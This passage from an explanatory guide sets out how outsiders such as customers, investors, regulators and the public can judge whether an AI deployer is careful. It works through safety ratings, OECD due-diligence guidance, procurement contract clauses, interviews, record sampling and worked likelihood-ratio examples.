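Researchers have made similar forecasts without a commercial rating. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues measured 258 features of organisations' networks from outside, without their cooperation. They trained a statistical model on some of more than 1,000 incidents from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on the rest. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that did not. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with about 1.1 for a clean pollution audit in Gujarat under the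 old rules.

Even so, if only 1% of organisations had an incident each year, a flagged organisation would have about an 8% chance of having one. That figure is useful to an insurer, but it is far from proof that a particular organisation is careless.

### Why observed behaviour may predict better

Liu and colleagues counted many faults that gave attackers no way in, such as websites with invalid security certificates and mail servers that let strangers send messages through them. They treated these faults as signs that an organisation lacked the policies or tools to catch mistakes. A careless organisation can't easily hide these faults, because the simplest way to look tidy from outside is to fix them. Writing a framework or answering a survey takes much less effort.

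Observations are also easier to keep up to date. Some of the lists Liu and colleagues used were updated daily, whereas the AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument by comparing the two kinds of rating on the same organisations and outcomes. Berg and colleagues measured whether ESG raters agree, not whether their ratings predict harm. Documents also have some value, since some answers on Marsh McLennan's security questionnaire were associated with fewer insurance claims. And companies may learn to fix only what a rater can see. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings partly because companies could more easily manipulate a single imperfect measure.

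Outsiders could apply the same idea to some AI deployers. A patient group could, without the hospitals' help, put the same 200 questions to the public chatbots of 30 hospitals every month, count the wrong answers, report them, and record how long each hospital took to correct them. This would not work for software that reads scans, because only the hospital can see what the software does.

### What a laboratory's rating says about its customers

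A supplier's quality affects its customers' risk. Marti (2024) matched American healthcare providers' data breaches to the technology products they used and found that a hospital's choice of product affected its security. But hospitals mostly followed their purchasing groups or the local market leader when choosing products, and did not seem to base the choice on security. They hardly reacted when a product turned out to have a weakness.

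If careful and careless hospitals choose AI models in similar ways, using a highly rated supplier is weak evidence that a hospital is careful. Suppose half of hospitals are careful, and 70% of careful hospitals and 60% of careless ones use a model from a top-rated laboratory. Learning that a hospital uses such a model would then raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 54%.

The rating covers only part of the system. A hospital adds its own instructions, data and permissions, and its patients may ask questions in languages that the raters never tested. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that a model's safety depends on the language, on whether it handles text or images, and on how evaluators test it. When Artificial Analysis tests a model that anyone can download, it leaves out the safety filters that a deployer might add, so a hospital's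 version could be safer than its score suggests.

Ratings are more relevant when the laboratory deploys the AI itself, as with a public chatbot, because the grade then covers some of the deployer's own conduct. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that other deployers ask their supplier for current test results, independent tests where they exist, incident procedures and plans for monitoring after launch. An outsider can ask a hospital or employer whether it obtained these and what it did with them.

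Outsiders can learn more from how a deployer reacts to bad news about its supplier than from the supplier's grade. A hospital that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro could say whether anyone there read FAR.AI's results, whether the results matter for how it uses the model, and what it changed. If the model only helps patients book appointments, changing nothing may be reasonable, provided that someone considered whether changes were needed.

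## Putting the signals together in a due-diligence review

Ratings, certificates, policies and test results can conflict. Buyers and investors deal with this in a due-diligence review, a structured investigation before they commit money. Other outsiders can use parts of the procedure. The main international guide for AI is *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is voluntary and covers a company's business partners as well as its own use of AI. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, calls the guidance useful but criticises it for not identifying many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

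Governments have more specific rules for buying AI. These mostly concern suppliers of AI systems, who are often developers, but their methods also work for judging deployers. Suppose a retailer wants to hire a recruitment agency that uses another company's AI tool to rank applicants. The agency is the deployer, and the retailer is the outsider.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The OECD suggests that a company with many AI systems send a short questionnaire about each one and investigate further only if the answers suggest a high risk. The company should consider how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. A chatbot that tells applicants when the office opens does not need a close look, but the agency's ranking tool does, because the OECD's examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts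 CVs.

The retailer can also estimate what a review is worth. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the agency is careless, and that a careless agency would cost it an extra £200,000 in legal claims and lost recruits. A review would then be worth at most 0.3 × £200,000, or £60,000, so paying £10,000 for one is probably a good investment. If a careless agency would cost only £5,000, a review would be worth at most £1,500, and a few emails would be enough. This calculation leaves out the harm to rejected applicants, which the retailer mostly doesn't pay for but a public body should include.

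### Public evidence, questions and documents

The retailer should begin with what it can find without asking the agency, such as policies, court cases and news reports, and then ask about any contradictions. For example, the agency's website might promise that a recruiter reads every application, while its two recruiters handle 100,000 applications a year. That would give them less than two and a half minutes for each one.

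The OECD lists what to ask a business partner:

- which standards it has committed to follow;
- which serious risks it has found, and how it decided which to deal with first;
- what it has done about them, and what it plans to do by when;
- how it tracks the results;
- what it has done to put right any harm.

If the partner doesn't answer, the OECD suggests using academic studies, campaign groups' reports and safety ratings while continuing to ask. Those sources mostly cover large developers, so the retailer's only evidence about a recruitment agency may be its refusal to answer. The OECD also suggests confidentiality agreements for information that a company can't publish. Trade secrets may explain why the agency doesn't publish a test report, but they are a weaker reason for withholding it from a customer who has signed such an agreement.

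The retailer should ask for existing documents, because the agency can't have tailored last year's monitoring report to the retailer's review. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies, require suppliers to provide test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and a signature would show the retailer whom to question.

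The retailer can also run its own test. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office tells federal agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, as far as is practicable. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data of their own choosing. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will meet in real use, and the vendor should not have access to them. The retailer could send the recruitment agency 100 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores.

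### Interviews

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a structure for interviews. An assessor identifies and interviews the system's leaders, designers and developers, the staff who put it into service, its users and the people it affects. The interviews cover every stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to the monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects the data, code and documents, then grades both the process and the results at each stage on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

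The system as a whole gets one of four grades. The top three depend on how well it meets baseline expectations and best practice, while the lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. Including the lowest grade is sensible because an assessor who saw very little might otherwise report only that there were no problems.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. Managers had pushed for the tool despite little evidence that it was feasible, and one of the four employees interviewed attributed this to the firm's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, which a public agency was still testing,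 helped allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed there, a user of the system, wanted to know how it affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Three different teams had worked on the system, and staff struggled to answer questions about work done long ago.

These interviews uncovered facts that a policy document would probably have left out. But the researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, so they did not test the half of the framework that grades results. No one has shown that systems with high grades cause less harm. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

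The retailer could separately interview the manager who chose the ranking tool, a recruiter who uses it every day, and whoever handles complaints, and ask each what happens when a recruiter disagrees with a score. If the manager describes an appeals procedure that the recruiter has never heard of, the procedure is probably not used in practice.

### Sampling records

Suppose the agency says that a recruiter reviews every rejection. The retailer could pick 30 rejected applicants at random, ask for the reviewer's notes on each, and check them in an afternoon. If 10% of rejections had no review, the retailer would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one applicant without notes.

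The retailer must choose the cases itself, from a complete list. It can check whether the list is complete by comparing its length with the number of applications in the agency's invoices or annual report. It should also look at the times in the log, because a recruiter who reviewed 40 rejections in one minute did not read them.

### Two deployers compared

After gathering evidence, an outsider can combine it using likelihood ratios, which compare how often careful and careless deployers show each signal. Suppose the outsider thinks each of two deployers is as likely to be careful as careless, so the starting odds for each are 1. The ratios below are illustrative, not measured.

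| Signal | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Written AI policy | Yes (1.5) | Yes (1.5) |
| Certificate | Yes (1.3) | No (0.8) |
| Insurance | Yes (1.2) | Not considered |
| Local validation report | Not considered | Yes (10) |
| Frank account of an incident | Not considered | Yes (4) |
| Odds of care | 2.34 | 48 |
| Chance of care | 70% | 98% |

For A, the odds are 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.34 to 1, a chance of 2.34/3.34, or 70%. For B, they are 1.5 × 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 48 to 1, a chance of 48/49, or 98%. A buyer who only counted credentials would prefer A, because B has no certificate and has admitted to an incident.

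The comparison still favours A too much because it leaves out A's lack of a published validation report. If half of careful deployers and 95% of careless ones publish no such report, its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. Including it lowers A's odds of being careful to 1.23, a probability of 55%.

The starting odds matter less for B than for A. If the outsider believed that only one deployer in five was careful, the original signals would imply a 37% chance that A is careful and a 92% chance that B is.

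### When signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among careful deployers and also among careless ones. For example, a careless deployer with a validation report must be no more likely than other careless deployers to give a frank account of an incident. This is doubtful, because one capable employee could write both documents even if the managers ignored them.

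Suppose 60% of careful deployers and 15% of careless ones would give a frank account, a ratio of 4. Among deployers that already have a validation report, suppose the figures are 60% and 30%, a ratio of only 2. B's odds of being careful then fall to 24, or a 96% chance. Even if the account added nothing, B's odds would be 12, or a 92% chance.

A's signals could overlap much more. One consultant may have written the policy, prepared A for certification and filled in the insurance application, in which case the three signals might show little more than that A hired a consultant. If the outsider counts only the strongest signal, the policy, A's chance of being careful is 60%.

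Reviewers can roughly allow for overlap by grouping the signals by who produced them, keeping the strongest in each group, and multiplying only those. This discards some information, but it avoids counting five signals from the same compliance office as independent evidence.

B's result depends mostly on its validation report. If the report contains only the vendor's figures, its ratio might be 1.2 instead of 10. With the incident account counted as 2, B's odds of being careful would then be 2.88, or a 74% chance, hardly better than A's original 70%. An outsider with one day for the review should therefore spend most of it checking that report. Because the ratios are guesses, it is safer to read 96% as "probably careful" than as a precise figure.

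### Good paperwork and bad care

A questionnaire becomes less useful as deployers learn what is in it. Consultants can sell ready-made answers, and a careless deployer can write the documents it knows reviewers will request. Kim and colleagues warn that organisations could use their framework for "performative compliance", and suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would help.

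Part of the review should therefore be unpredictable, for the same reason that Vought wants agencies to keep their test data from vendors. The retailer could send 20 questions in advance and ask five more at the meeting. It could choose on the day which records to inspect, or ask to see last week's monitoring report on screen. An agency that monitors its tool can open that report in a minute or two.

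The size of the deployer also affects how much its paperwork should count. Suppose 5% of careful small agencies and 4% of careless ones have a certificate. The ratio for not having one is then 95/96, or 0.99, so its absence should hardly affect the retailer's judgement. If 98% of careful large companies and 93% of careless ones have an AI policy, the ratio for having one is only 1.05. An outsider who used the same ratios for everyone would be too harsh on small careful deployers and too generous to large careless ones.

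A small deployer can show that it uses AI carefully without a file of documents. A dentist could open the software, point to the last X-ray it got wrong and explain what the practice did next. The OECD accepts that small firms can't do as much as large ones and encourages them to share the costs, but it wants the effort to match the severity of the possible harm. A small clinic can reasonably do without an AI committee, but it should still test a tool that might miss cancers. At a large company, an outsider can assume that the policies exist, pick a branch at random and ask the staff what they do when the system makes a mistake.

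Former staff and people affected by the system are useful witnesses because the deployer did not choose them. A former recruiter may know whether anyone ever overruled the ranking tool. Some former staff will have a grudge, and others may have signed agreements that stop them talking, so it is best to speak to several and ask about facts that a record could confirm. Rejected applicants need simpler questions than managers do. A participant in the housing study thought people in need of housing might not understand the framework's questions at all. The retailer could ask applicants whether anyone told them software had ranked them, whether they challenged the result, and what happened if they did.

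### What different outsiders can get

| Outsider | What they can usually obtain | Main limitation | A good use of limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Policies, ratings, court records, news, their own experience | The deployer can ignore them | Ask one precise question, preferably through a union or patient group |
| Business customer | Answers, confidential documents, a trial, interviews | Less influence after signing | Test the system and sample records before signing |
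| Investor | Much the same before a private investment; mostly public information at a listed company | May see summaries instead of records | Ask which test result the board last discussed |
| Regulator | Records and interviews, where the law allows | Few inspectors and a limited remit | Choose deployers and records at random |

The public can get more information from American federal agencies than from most private deployers. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that agencies must publish plans for complying with the government's AI rules and update their lists of AI uses every year. A resident could pick one use from an agency's list and ask when the agency last tested that system. Outsiders often won't have enough evidence to judge a private company.

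The OECD suggests that investors ask a company for a clear reason for adopting AI and raise concerns with it directly. If that fails, they can file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell their shares. The advice is for investors in companies that develop AI, but it works equally well for investors in a listed hospital group.

### What a willingness to sign reveals

Contract terms protect the customer, and a deployer's reaction to them is also evidence of how careful it is. Audit rights, incident-notice clauses and indemnities should all burden a careless deployer more than a careful one, but only under certain conditions.

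The European Commission's model clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a calendar year and whenever the system changes substantially. The supplier must let the auditors interview its staff and visit its premises, and the buyer may publish the auditors' conclusions. If the auditors find defects and the supplier does not fix them by the deadline in the report, the supplier is in default. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations.

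The clauses are not binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, and a lighter version exists for systems that are not high-risk. Even that version may be excessive in many cases, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private organisations can use the clauses too, so the retailer could adapt them for the agency.

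An agency's agreement to an audit clause is informative only if the agency expects to be audited. Suppose a bad audit would cost a careless agency £200,000 in lost business. If its customers audit one contract in 50, signing would cost it an expected £4,000, which it may accept. If they audit every second contract, the expected cost is £100,000. The retailer should therefore propose a date for the first audit and see how the agency reacts.

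A careless supplier that never looks for incidents can easily accept a contract clause that requires it to report them, even within a short deadline. The customer should therefore compare the notices it receives with the errors in its own sample of cases. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, proposed such a clause for language models that process government data. The draft required suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours and to pass the relevant duties on to their subcontractors, according to PubK, a publication on government contracts. The agency issued the clause in October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

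An *indemnity* is a promise to cover a customer's losses if a third party makes a claim against the customer. Suppose a careful agency has a 1% chance each year of causing a £300,000 discrimination claim against the retailer, and a careless one has a 6% chance. An indemnity would cost the careful agency an average of £3,000 a year and the careless one £18,000. If the retailer offers an extra £6,000 a year for the indemnity, the careful agency can expect to gain £3,000 a year and the careless one to lose £12,000, so an agency that knows it is careless should refuse.

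This works only if the agency could pay. A firm with £20,000 in the bank risks little by promising £300,000, because it would go bankrupt first. The retailer should therefore ask what assets or insurance support the promise. The promise may also not cover every relevant claim. The indemnity in the European clauses covers claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". A patient's injury claim may fall outside it, so a hospital would need to add such claims explicitly.

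The contract should also cover changes to the model. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors either to show that a new version meets performance standards before deploying it, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. A supplier that already tests its updates can easily accept such a term.

Careful suppliers may still refuse some terms for good reasons. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the American clause partly because it might exclude open-source AI and because of its "unbiased AI principles". Neither objection shows that a company handles incidents badly. A large supplier may also refuse to change its standard contract for anyone, and a small one that needs the work may sign any terms it is offered.

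A buyer can make refusals more informative by removing good reasons to refuse. The June draft protected trade secrets, capped one kind of liability, and required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the retailer offers similar protections, the agency has fewer good reasons to refuse. It may still refuse to show the retailer's staff other clients' files, but it could offer to let an independent auditor in instead. If it rejects every check and proposes no alternative, the retailer should probably hire a different agency.
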